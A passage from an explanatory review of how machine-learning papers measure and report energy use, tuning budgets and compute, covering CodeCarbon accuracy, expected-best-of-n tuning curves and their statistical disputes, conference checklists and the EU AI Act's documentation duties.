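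Researchers can also run software that tracks power during an experiment. CodeCarbon, a widely used tool, adds power readings from the GPU and main processor to an estimate for memory, then multiplies the total by the PUE, as *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) explains. When it can't get a power reading from the hardware, it assumes the chip draws half its rated power, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on AI in education.

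Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked both approaches against a wall-socket electricity meter, using 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on one workstation. CodeCarbon's figures followed the general pattern but were consistently 20 to 30 percent too low, because software can't measure losses in the power supply or the electricity used by fans and other devices. The ML Emissions Calculator's method, which assumes a constant power draw, was wrong by up to 40 percent in either direction and was most accurate for mid-sized models. The method assumed 300 watts for the GPU, while the machine drew up to 534 watts with the most demanding model.

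If CodeCarbon always underestimated energy use by 25 percent, it would still rank models correctly, but an underestimate that varies between 20 and 30 percent can reverse a close comparison. For example, a model that uses 100 watt-hours might be recorded as using 80, and one that uses 110 as using 77. The ranking would still be correct if the models' true energy use differed by more than about 14 percent. Fischer tested only one machine and measured only inference, so the range may be different elsewhere. Errors were much larger when the models ran on the CPU alone.

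Shared computers can cause the opposite error. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) reports that CodeCarbon can't measure individual processor cores, so it overestimates an experiment's processor energy on a shared system. Henderson and colleagues had handled this earlier by assigning each program a share of the power in proportion to its use of the machine. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), which compares AI agents on software tasks, uses a CodeCarbon setting that also estimates the tested program's share of the power.

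Agreement between two tools is weak evidence that either is right, because most of the tools in the survey *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (2025) rely on the same power counters built into Intel processors. A basic wall meter costs less than ten euros and avoids this problem on a single workstation, but in a data centre researchers would need power units that meter each outlet.

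### Which figures answer which question

The right measure depends on what a reader wants to know, and most questions need more than one figure.

| Question | Figures needed |
|---|---|
| Does one design need less computation than another? | Operations for each at the same accuracy, and the software used |
| Can a small laboratory run the experiment? | Peak memory, type and number of chips, running time |
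| Will the model respond quickly enough? | Measured time per input on the intended hardware, software and batch size |
| How much electricity did the project use, and what did it emit? | Measured energy for all runs, PUE, and carbon intensity at that place and time |
| Did one method get more tuning than another? | Number of trials and total operations for each method |

An operation count is the most useful single figure for the first and last questions, which are closest to the fair comparisons that Schwartz and colleagues wanted. Measured energy is clearly better for the environmental question, though an old operation count still has some value there because a reader can combine it with the chip type to make a rough estimate.

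The critics want authors to report more than Schwartz and colleagues asked for. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure and plotting quality against each one. They accept that nobody can time a model on all hardware, so they ask authors to limit efficiency claims to the setup they tested. Henderson and colleagues, like Patterson and colleagues, want authors to report energy use and emissions, and encourage them to count all their experiments.

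## Reporting accuracy as a function of the tuning budget

Schwartz and colleagues asked authors to report a curve of expected score against tuning budget. In the same year, *Show Your Work*, by Dodge and colleagues, gave a method for calculating this curve and included the curve in a checklist for authors. The method needs no extra training because it uses the validation scores a random search has already produced.

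### The expected best of n trials

Suppose a researcher has run B random trials and kept every score. The highest score shows what B trials achieved, but a reader who can run only n trials wants to know the best score that n trials would reach on average.

In random search the trials are independent, and their scores all come from the same distribution. Let V be the score of one trial. The best of n trials is no higher than some value v only if every one of the n scores is no higher than v, so

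P(max ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ

If 80 percent of the settings score 0.75 or less, for example, there is a 64 percent chance that the better of two trials scores 0.75 or less.

Nobody knows P(V ≤ v) exactly, so Dodge and colleagues estimate it by the share of the observed scores that are no higher than v. (One equation in the paper averages over n trials at this step, but the average should run over all B.) With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, that share is j/B for the jth score. The chance that the jth score is the best of n is therefore (j/B)ⁿ − ((j−1)/B)ⁿ. Multiplying each score by its chance and adding the results gives the estimate:

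expected best = Σ vⱼ × [(j/B)ⁿ − ((j−1)/B)ⁿ]

If five trials score 0.60, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.80, the estimate for n = 1 is their average, 0.714, because each score has a weight of one fifth. For n = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, which gives 0.750. For n = 5, the top score has a weight of 67 percent, and the estimate is 0.781.

The same weights give the standard deviation of the best score, which is 0.048 for n = 2 and 0.028 for n = 5. Dodge and colleagues shade this range around their curves. The shading shows how much the best score depends on luck in a search of a given size, but not how far the estimated curve may be from the true one. This error later became the main statistical problem with the method.

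*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) had proposed the formula a year earlier, under the name "expected best-out-of-n" performance, to replace the usual "best single model" score. Lucic and colleagues had estimated the same quantity for image generators by repeatedly drawing random samples from their trials. The formula gives the value their estimate would approach with unlimited resampling.

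### How the preferred method changes with the budget

In their first case study, Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a small neural network. The task was to sort sentences into five grades from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than about 10 tuning trials, and the network did better with more. After 50 trials each, the best scores were 39.8 percent for logistic regression and 40.5 percent for the network. A reader who saw only these two scores would choose the network even with a small budget.

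Measuring the budget in trials also favours the network here, because each of its trials takes longer. Training took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the network on a GPU, so all 50 trials of logistic regression take about as long as two trials of the network. If the budget were measured in time, logistic regression would keep its lead for longer.

The second case study measures the budget in time. It compares ways of turning words into embeddings, the lists of numbers that a text classifier takes as input. GloVe gives each word one fixed list, while ELMo, a trained network, produces different lists for the same word in different sentences. Researchers can leave ELMo unchanged (frozen) or train it further on the new task (fine-tuned).

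| Time available | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | GloVe alone |
| About 6 hours to 1 day | GloVe with frozen ELMo |
| 10 days | GloVe with fine-tuned ELMo |

Peters, Ruder and Smith had recommended frozen ELMo over fine-tuned ELMo. The curves support this recommendation for mid-range tuning budgets but not for a budget of ten days.

Dodge and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how much tuning is needed to match a published score. One of their examples was SciTail, which tests whether a model can tell when one scientific statement follows from another. The paper introducing SciTail compared four models and concluded that its own, DGEM, was the best. When Dodge and colleagues reran the comparison, the number of trials needed to match the published scores ranged from 2, for a baseline that counts overlapping words, to 20, for DGEM. With larger budgets, all four models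 scored substantially higher than published, and their ranking changed with the budget.

BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage of text, needed about 55 trials, or 18 GPU-days, to match its published score. The original paper did not report a tuning budget.

Such figures estimate how much computation someone would need to reach the same score with random search. They don't establish how much the original researchers used, because people who know a model well may find good settings by hand in far fewer trials. The estimates also depend on the ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose to search, since the original papers didn't give any.

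### Comparing methods with unequal budgets

Dodge and colleagues give a rule for papers in which one method received more tuning than another. If the method with the smaller budget wins, the conclusion stands, because more tuning would only help it. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. Their example is the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned for about 1,500 trials. If a new model beats it after 100 trials, the result supports the new model, but if the new model loses, it might only need more tuning.

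The rule guards against unfair comparisons but not against chance. In the earlier example of two equally good methods, one tuned with 100 trials and the other with 10, the method with 10 trials still wins 9 percent of the time. A narrow win on the smaller budget therefore needs a check for random variation.

If researchers publish every score, readers can often resolve the ambiguous case as well. They can calculate the more heavily tuned method's expected best score at the smaller budget and compare the two methods at that budget, which is the adjustment Bajgar and colleagues had in mind.

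In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) study programs that learn to control a machine from recorded data alone. Researchers then have to try each controller on the machine, which can be slow or expensive, so the paper defines the budget as the number of controllers tried. It applies the formula to published results for a simulated hopping robot, and the table shows two of the seven methods. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions, while CQL also tries to improve on them.

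| Controllers tried | Behavioural cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 8 | not run | 2,391 |
| 30 | not run | 2,832 |

With three trials each, cloning scores 5 percent higher than CQL. The final figures are 2,832 for CQL after 30 trials and 2,179 for cloning after three. A standard results table would omit the trial counts, and CQL would appear to be 30 percent better. These data don't show which would score higher with 30 trials each. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then gave three methods equal budgets on problems in finance, energy management and industrial control, and simple imitation was again competitive when few controllers could be tried.

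### The dispute over bias

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula's estimates are too low on average for any n greater than 1, unless all settings score the same. For n = 1, the estimate is correct on average.

The formula treats n new trials as n draws from the old scores with replacement, so it can draw the same trial more than once. In the five-score example, five such draws miss the 0.80 about a third of the time, so the estimate for n = 5 is 0.781 even though the best of the five actual trials scored 0.80.

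Tang and colleagues' alternative draws trials without replacement and averages the best score from every possible group of n different trials. For n = 2, the five scores form ten pairs. The better score is 0.80 in four pairs, 0.75 in three, 0.72 in two and 0.70 in one, so the average is 0.759. For n = 5 there is only one group, so the estimate is 0.800.

| n | Dodge and colleagues' formula | Unbiased version |
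|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.759 |
| 3 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| 4 | 0.775 | 0.790 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 0.800 |

Bias matters most when it affects one method more than another. Tang and colleagues tuned an LSTM and a simpler network to classify news documents, then fitted a smooth distribution to each set of scores so that they could simulate thousands of searches with a known answer. The LSTM was harder to tune but scored higher with enough tuning. With 25 trials per search, the original formula on average ranked the simpler network higher for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, even though the LSTM was better at those budgets. The bias probably hurt the LSTM more because its best settings were rarer, and methods with rare but excellent settings benefit most from tuning.

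Tang and colleagues also tested bootstrap confidence intervals, which are made by resampling the observed trials many times and recording how much the estimate varies. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only about 70 percent of the time by n = 20. Resampling cannot produce a score above the best one observed, so it gives little information about how much better an unseen setting might be. The same problem affects the intervals that Lucic and colleagues had published for image generators.

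The original team replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They accepted the proof but argued that an unbiased estimate can still be worse if it varies more from sample to sample. They compared the two formulas and a third of their own by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, which counts both bias and variability. In simulated searches of 30 trials, the original formula had the lowest mean squared error. The unbiased formula varied the most, while the third varied the least but had the largest bias.

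The 2021 paper also tests how often each formula ranks the worse model first. In 100 real trials of a neural network and of a simpler classifier, the network was better at every budget. The paper then draws many samples of 15 to 30 trials from each set and compares the formulas' estimates for the full size of each sample. The unbiased version ranked the simpler classifier first more often than the other two did. The paper therefore recommends the original formula, and Kurenkov and Kolesnikov adopted it for that reason.

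When n equals the number of trials run, the unbiased estimate is the best observed score. The second experiment therefore also tests the usual practice of comparing two best scores, which was less reliable than the original formula. This is a good argument for the curve even if a reader cares only about the largest budget. But the experiment covers one pair of models, and Tang and colleagues had already found a pair for which the bias reversed the ranking. Neither formula is better in every case, and neither shows whether there are enough trials to support a conclusion.

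### Confidence bands

*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) showed that the number of trials matters more than the choice between the two formulas. Lourie, Cho and He took two samples of 25 trials per model from Tang and colleagues' document-classification data. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the simpler network after 20 trials by the original formula and after 13 by the unbiased one. In the other, the LSTM never overtook it by either formula, and a researcher who had only one of the samples would have had no warning that the results could differ this much.

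Their solution is a pair of bands that contain the whole true curve with a chosen probability. It has four steps:

1. Sort the observed scores. For each one, calculate a range for the share of all possible settings that score no higher. Statistical theory gives this range from the score's rank alone, whatever the distribution of scores looks like, provided it is continuous.
2. Widen the ranges until all of them hold at once with the chosen probability, such as 80 percent.
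3. Raise the limits to the power k, which turns limits for one trial into limits for the best of k trials, by the same rule that Dodge and colleagues used.
4. Read off the lowest and highest plausible median for each k.

Lourie and colleagues prefer the median to the average because it is easy to interpret (half of all searches do better and half do worse) and because it needs fewer trials to produce narrow confidence bands. In simulations based on 1,024 trials of each of two language models, the bands contained the true curve as often as intended.

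They tentatively suggest three grades of evidence for comparing two methods. The evidence is weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap, in each case over a substantial part of the range. With 48 trials each, they found strong evidence at every budget that the language model DeBERTaV3 was better than its predecessor DeBERTa. They found only weak evidence that the default of three passes through the training data was slightly better than searching between one and four, after allowing for the difference in compute.

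A researcher needs about 6.25 × k trials to put an upper limit on the best score from k trials at 80 percent confidence. With 48 trials, the upper band is therefore informative only for budgets of up to about eight. Half of all eight-trial searches end below the score that beats 91.7 percent of settings (0.917⁸ = 0.5), and 48 trials are barely enough to locate that score. A claim about budgets of 20 trials would need about 125 trials. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge the extra compute but expect to save resources overall by preventing faulty conclusions. They don't try to measure those savings.

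### Extrapolating beyond the trials already run

Dodge and colleagues made no claim about budgets larger than the one they had used. Lourie, He and Cho (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* that extrapolating to larger budgets is possible because the error follows a simple pattern near the best settings. Moving a hyperparameter away from its best value raises the error roughly in proportion to the square of the distance, and retraining with the same settings adds normally distributed noise.

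Without the noise, the share of settings whose error is at most y is proportional to

(y − α)^(γ/2)

where α is the lowest possible error and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning those that make a real difference near the best settings. The best of k trials typically falls in about the top 1/k of settings, so its distance from the lowest possible error shrinks in proportion to k^(−2/γ). If two hyperparameters matter, ten times as many trials cut the remaining error above the minimum to a tenth. If four matter, they cut it only to about a third.

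This describes diminishing returns more precisely than the logarithmic relation in "Green AI" does. Each tenfold increase in trials achieves the same fraction of the remaining possible gain, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

To test the theory, Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 models in each of three settings: a language model with 33 million parameters, DeBERTaV3 on a language-understanding task, and an image classifier. The formula that includes noise closely matched the results over the best 34 to 57 percent of trials. It described nearly the whole tuning curve, because even one or two random trials usually reach that range.

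They then fitted the formula to only 48 trials from each setting. The older bands again stopped being informative after eight trials, while the new bands stayed informative past 48 and contained the true curve wherever the older ones did. The evidence is promising but limited to three fairly small models, and the researcher has to judge by eye where the formula begins to apply.

The soundest way to compare two methods now is to run random search on both, publish every score and plot the median curves with the 2023 bands. The 2025 formula is useful with few trials or for judging whether further tuning is worthwhile, provided its assumptions fit the scores. The original formula is still convenient for a rough curve, but with 20 or 30 trials it can easily rank the methods in the wrong order.

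### Search ranges, search methods and past experience

Every version of the curve depends on the ranges from which the researcher draws the hyperparameters. Suppose two methods are equally good, one new and one in use for years. Good learning rates cover a tenth of the wide range searched for the new method and half of the narrow range known from experience with the old one. Reaching a 95 percent chance of finding a good learning rate takes 29 trials for the new method and 5 for the old. The curves would make the old method look much easier to tune, although the difference comes from earlier experiments that the tuning budget leaves out.

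Dodge and colleagues raise this problem and doubt there is a simple way to make such comparisons fair. Equal numbers of trials don't solve it, and researchers usually can't measure how much past work went into narrowing a hyperparameter's search range.

The range of settings searched can also change which method appears best. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison of optimizers on an image classifier. Adam did worse than the simpler optimizer SGD when they tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, but was about as accurate when they also tuned epsilon, a setting that stabilises Adam's steps. Results varied little between repeated runs in both cases, so a test of statistical significance would not have revealed that the ranking depended on the tuning.

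One response is to treat the hyperparameter search range as part of the method. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, define an optimizer as an update rule together with a distribution from which to draw its hyperparameters, and argue that inventors should supply both. They compared optimizers on nine tasks, keeping each optimizer's distribution the same across tasks. Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice, even at large budgets. But inventors had not supplied distributions, so Teja S and colleagues had to estimate them, and their choices still influenced the result.

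The curve also requires independent trials. In Bayesian optimisation and manual tuning, earlier results influence later trials, so the rule P(V ≤ v)ⁿ no longer applies. A researcher could repeat the entire search many times and average the results, but Teja S and colleagues consider that impractical. Melis and colleagues ran 1,500 trials with a Bayesian method, so those trials can't produce a valid curve. According to Lourie and colleagues, researchers can still stop weak trials early if they fix the stopping thresholds in advance. They think random search is good enough for comparing methods, and that people can use a faster search when they only want the best settings. However, random search works poorly when many hyperparameters matter at once.

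### When more tuning lowers the test score

The expected best validation score cannot fall as the number of trials grows. The test score of the chosen setting can fall, however, because a longer search is more likely to find a setting that scores best on the validation data by luck.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens by reanalysing seven public collections of tuning runs. They left out the runs in which tuning had barely improved the test score at any point, about 38.5 percent of the total. In about 60 percent of the rest, the final choice was as good on the test data as any earlier choice. In about 10 percent, the final choice was worse than the setting the search started from. The problem was most serious with small data sets.

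Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026), in *Beyond Foundation Models*, found a similar limit when they tuned three types of model on 51 tabular data sets. They compared the test scores of random searches of different sizes with those of 200-trial searches. The larger searches did best at 500 to 750 trials, but even then won at most 53 percent of the comparisons. With 4,000 trials they won 49 to 51 percent, so 20 times as much computation brought no benefit.

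This weakens the rule for unequal budgets. A method that wins on validation scores with the smaller budget should still win with more trials, since extra trials can't lower its score on average, but more tuning might have lowered its test score. This also gives critics of heavy tuning their clearest example of compute used without any benefit, at least for small data sets.

Researchers can estimate how much of the gain from tuning carries over to test data without running more trials. Bajgar and colleagues weight each trial's test score by the probability that the trial would have the best validation score among n trials. The weighted average is the expected test score of the setting a researcher would choose after n trials. If validation and test scores follow bell curves, the expected gain on test data is the expected validation gain from picking the best of n, in standard deviations, multiplied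 by the correlation between the two scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 10 trials would be about 0.77 standard deviations above the mean on test data, compared with 1.54 on validation data. In some of Bajgar and colleagues' experiments the correlation was close to zero, so choosing the run with the best validation score barely improved the test score.

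## What conferences and regulators ask for, and what authors report

Readers can plot accuracy against tuning budget for a published method only if its authors report the number of trials and the ranges they searched. Few authors reported either in 2019, when Dodge and colleagues proposed that curve. They randomly selected 50 papers with modelling experiments from EMNLP 2018, a leading language-processing conference, and checked what each reported.

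| Information | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| Split into training, validation and test data | 92% |
| Best hyperparameters (at least some) | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation score | 24% |
| Hardware | 18% |
| Running time | 14% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Spread of scores | 10% |
| Search ranges | 8% |

Thirty-seven papers gave at least some of their winning settings, but only five gave the number of trials. Readers could copy the settings without knowing whether finding them had taken five trials or five thousand. Because the sample is small, the share of all such EMNLP papers that gave the number of trials could have been anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent.

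### From a suggested checklist to a required one

Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists that authors fill in when they submit a paper. NeurIPS introduced one in 2018 and required it for every submission the next year. Dodge and colleagues built on it with a checklist for language papers that covered hardware and average running time. For any hyperparameter search, their checklist also covered the ranges searched, the number of trials, the search method and the curve of expected scores.

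The language-processing conferences adopted a checklist in 2020. The January 2021 version, *NLP Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), requests the total computational budget, the average running time of each model, or an estimate of the energy cost. Either the GPU-hours for developing Strubell and colleagues' grammar model or those for training it once would have satisfied this item, although the first figure was about 2,000 times the second.

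Later that year, ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system that these conferences share, replaced its separate ethics and reproducibility checklists with a single one, as it announced in *Arr Changes December* (2021). Jesse Dodge helped write the new checklist, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. Authors now have to say whether they reported the number of parameters, the total computational budget and the hardware, and whether they discussed their hyperparameter search. It is unclear from the wording whether the total budget includes the search.

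Since EMNLP 2025, the conferences have published each accepted paper's checklist as an appendix (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Organisers can also reject a paper without review if its answers are misleading. Published answers can still give little detail. In one ACL Rolling Review (2025) checklist, the whole answer on computational budget is "YES, section 3 and section 4".

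*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares eight conferences' rules, which differ greatly.

| Conference | Compute figures authors must address | Question about runs left out of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Hardware, compute for each run, estimated total | Yes |
| ICML | Amount of compute and type of hardware | No |
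| ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL | Model size, total budget, hardware | No |
| ICLR, COLM | None (optional in a reproducibility statement) | No |

NeurIPS comes closest to what "Green AI" originally asked for. Its guidelines tell authors to disclose "whether the full research project required more compute than the experiments reported", and give preliminary and failed experiments as examples. NeurIPS says that organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but an author can answer "no" to an item and still have the paper reviewed. The guideline also requires authors only to say whether they used more compute, not to estimate how much.

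The computer-vision conference CVPR used a separate compute form in 2026. Every author must submit it, but only a special committee reads it, and the answers don't affect acceptance, according to CVPR. Authors who fill in more sections can win awards, and the top award requires logs from Weights & Biases, a service that records experiments as they run. CVPR instructs authors with several models to report the strongest one, along with the strongest baseline (CVPR, 2026). Compute figures for the baseline are rare elsewhere and could help reveal unequal treatment of the two models. However, a figure for only the strongest model omits the compute used to train the team's other models during development.

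### How authors answer the question about unreported runs

Four papers from 2026 show how much answers to the NeurIPS item can differ. All four answer "yes" to its main question, whether the paper gives enough information about computing resources for others to reproduce the experiments.

Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues (2026) give the most informative answer in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling*, a paper on neural networks that speed up a mathematical method for reconstructing CT scans. They state that the whole project took "several times the compute of the reported runs". They trained about 20 further models that they did not use, most of them smaller or trained for less time.

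They also give running times, so a reader can roughly check this statement. One full training run took about 17 hours on a single GPU, and they ran it five times. Adding one 6-hour fine-tuning run and two learned baselines that took 17 and 34 hours brings the reported training to about 142 hours. Twenty more full-length runs would have taken 340 hours, bringing the project's total to 3.4 times the reported training. Most of the extra runs were shorter, so the true multiple for training was probably lower, unless the team's architecture searches added much more.

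*Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate* (Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek, 2026), which compares methods for finding useful molecules in only 30 attempts, gives more precise totals for the work it reports. These come to about 6,300 hours of computing, most of them on ordinary processors. The paper says that preliminary and failed runs used further compute, but doesn't estimate how much. *Causal Edit Serialization* (Robinson, 2026) also acknowledges preliminary experiments and leaves them out of the recorded GPU-hours.

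The fourth paper, *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, is itself about hyperparameter search. Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) ran six search methods on 3,095 tuning problems and trained models to imitate those methods. In their answer, they report 1,872 GPU-hours for training and 50,595 processor-hours for creating the data, but they don't say whether the project needed more compute than that.

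These four papers show that a team can answer "yes" whether it gives a rough multiple for its unreported work, acknowledges that work without a number, or doesn't mention it. Only the paper by Häusner and colleagues lets a reader estimate the development compute. Four papers are too few to establish how authors usually respond.

### What authors of foundation-model papers left out

Hao and colleagues studied reporting on a much larger scale. They used keywords to select 5,889 papers about foundation models (large models, such as GPT, that people adapt to many tasks) from the 34,828 papers accepted at the eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. They added 628 papers rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to search the text of all 6,517 papers for hardware details.

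It found that 16.5 percent of them reported the number of GPUs. The share that named the type of GPU is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 16.8 percent in one place and 24.2 percent in another. Fewer, 12.9 percent, reported how long it took to run a trained model.

To check these results, Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, and two researchers read the same papers. The published comparison seems to contain a labelling error.

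| Detail | Papers whose authors gave it in the survey | Papers in which human readers reportedly found it | Stated share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 172 | 59.7% |
| Type of GPU | 292 | 141 | 48.3% |
| GPU-hours | 281 | 249 | 88.6% |

The third column probably counts the papers in which the detail was absent, because dividing it by the second column gives exactly the share missing in every row. For GPU-hours, 249 of 281 papers is 88.6 percent. If so, 116 of the 288 papers gave the number of GPUs (40 percent), 151 of 292 gave the type (52 percent) and only 32 of 281 gave GPU-hours (11 percent).

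The error affects how far to trust the 16.5 percent. GPT-4o mini found the number of GPUs in 116 of the surveyed papers. The count of 172 given for human readers is poor evidence that the software missed any, because 172 is exactly 288 minus 116. Taken at face value, it would mean that the software missed a third of the papers in which human readers found the number.

Hao and colleagues also compared the GPU numbers in published papers with the authors' own answers for 140 papers, 24 more than the 116 in which the software found a number. The software therefore probably missed some. If it missed the same proportion everywhere, the true reporting rate would be about 20 percent rather than 16.5. Chen and colleagues found a much higher rate, 49 percent, for language-processing papers of 2025, but they studied different conferences and later years. A cautious conclusion is that most foundation-model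 papers of 2022 to 2024 omitted the number of GPUs, and that the exact share is unknown.

The comparison of 140 papers is more relevant to tuning. In 65 cases (46.4 percent), the first author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated. The numbers matched in 54 cases (38.6 percent), and in 21 (15 percent) the author reported fewer. Respondents said the extra GPUs may have gone to experiments left out of the paper. They had also often used several hardware setups but described only the one used for the largest set of experiments.

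These figures don't measure how much compute went unreported. Some authors may have misremembered, as the 21 lower answers suggest, and the volunteers who answered, each offered a $20 gift card, may differ from other authors. More importantly, the figures compare only numbers of GPUs. A team that tunes for six months on four GPUs and then trains its final model on the same four would count as a match, even if its paper mentioned none of the tuning. Unreported experiments could therefore be more common than 46.4 percent suggests.

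### Whether checklists changed what authors report

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to the NLP conferences' checklist. They found evidence that authors reported more about efficiency, validation scores and hyperparameters after the checklist was introduced. However, authors fill in the checklist themselves, and ticking a box is easier than supplying the information. Someone who had reported only the average running time could truthfully answer "yes" to the item on compute.

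Other evidence also suggests that checklists increase reporting, but it is no more decisive. Henderson and colleagues found that 46 of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019, the first year the conference required a checklist, reported their hardware, compared with 18 percent of the 2018 EMNLP papers. But NeurIPS is a different conference, and its authors may have reported more even before the checklist. Hao and colleagues write that conferences with compute requirements tend to have higher reporting rates, but this comparison has the same weakness. Checklists were spreading during the rise that Chen and colleagues measured between 2020 and 2025, but GPUs were also becoming scarcer and more expensive, which gave authors other reasons to mention them.

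A conference could settle the question by asking a random half of its authors to report compute and comparing their papers with the rest, but none of these studies did that.

Authors might also worry that honest answers will hurt their chances of acceptance. In the responses that Magnusson and colleagues studied, 62.7 percent of answers were "yes", and papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted (r² = 0.53). For all but three items, a "yes" went with a higher acceptance rate. Better reporting may not be the cause, since careful researchers probably both keep better records and write better papers.

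Papers with "yes" for every item did worse than this trend would predict. *Reproducibility in NLP* takes this as a sign that reviewers judged the papers rather than just counting the answers. The result is also consistent with some authors ticking every box without much thought.

There is less evidence on whether the amount of compute itself affects acceptance. Among the ICLR papers that Hao and colleagues examined, rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two groups overlapped almost completely. COLM asks reviewers to remember that most researchers don't have access to large-scale compute. A reviewer who follows that advice would have less reason to reject a paper for a small compute budget, but the advice doesn't protect an author who reports a very large one.

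### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to many companies that release models without submitting a paper and so aren't subject to conference rules. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, if the models are available in the EU.

Under Annex XI of the Act, providers must keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used to train the model (such as the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the compute if they don't know it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

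The public doesn't see the figures for training compute and energy that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document. Providers must give them on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities, which have to protect trade secrets. The Act also lists what providers must tell companies that build products on their models, but the list includes neither figure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a standard form for the documentation and also reserves both figures for regulators.

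Whether experiments count matters most near the threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when the total compute used for training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must then notify the Commission and meet stricter safety duties. The preamble includes compute for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. It doesn't mention ablations or discarded tuning trials. The most natural reading is that the total covers the work that went into the released model, not all the compute used in development.

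Whether experiments count toward the threshold could decide how the law treats a model. Training the larger Apertus model took about two-thirds as many operations as the threshold. A model with a final run of that size would cross the threshold if its experiments counted and took about half as many operations as the run.

The documentation duties took effect on August 2, 2025, for new models, while providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In late 2026, regulators can therefore demand compute and energy figures for recent models, but researchers who want to compare two methods cannot.

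### Burden, secrecy and verification

The CVPR form lets authors opt out if they explain why. The reasons CVPR lists are lack of time to gather the records, proprietary information, competition and institutional policy. These cover most objections to mandatory reporting.

How much work it takes to report compute depends mainly on whether the team kept records. Průšek and colleagues calculated their hours with a script that read the times stored in their result files, which is easy to run once written. Reconstructing a year of unlogged experiments on a shared cluster is much harder, but a rough estimate would often be enough. For Strubell and colleagues' grammar model, even an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two would have shown that tuning used most of the compute.

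A more serious objection for companies is that publishing total compute can reveal to competitors how much they spend and how efficiently they work. The AI Act and the CVPR form both address this by keeping the figures confidential. That may be enough for a regulator or an organiser who wants to know how much compute a field uses, but it doesn't help a reader who suspects that the authors gave their own method 100 trials and the baseline 10. Authors could let readers check this by publishing the number of trials for each method, or the ratio of the two tuning budgets, without revealing total compute.

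Patterson and colleagues raised the hardest objection, that readers cannot verify claims about preliminary work. Readers can check the compute reported for a final run against the size of the model and its training data, but they have no similar way to check the number of abandoned runs. Experiment logs, which CVPR encourages authors to submit, help only in part, because they can prove that certain runs took place but not that there were no others. Authors also have a reason to understate how much they tuned their own method, since reporting less tuning makes its lead look more convincing.

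For this reason, a reported total is best treated as a minimum, but it is still worth requesting. Readers already take authors' word for much of a paper, including how they chose their hyperparameters and how often they looked at the test set. The survey by Hao and colleagues also suggests that many omissions are not meant to conceal anything. When asked directly, 65 of 140 first authors gave a higher number of GPUs than they had published.

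## Whether efficiency lowers the total footprint

A complete record of compute doesn't by itself reduce emissions. Schwartz and colleagues expected efficiency to reduce them, since a result that takes less computation usually takes less electricity. But people may produce more results when each one takes less computation, so total emissions may stay the same or rise.

### The forecast of a plateau

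Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink within the decade if the whole field adopted four practices.

| Practice | Claimed reduction |
|---|---|
| Choose an efficient model, such as a mixture of experts | 5–10 times less computation |
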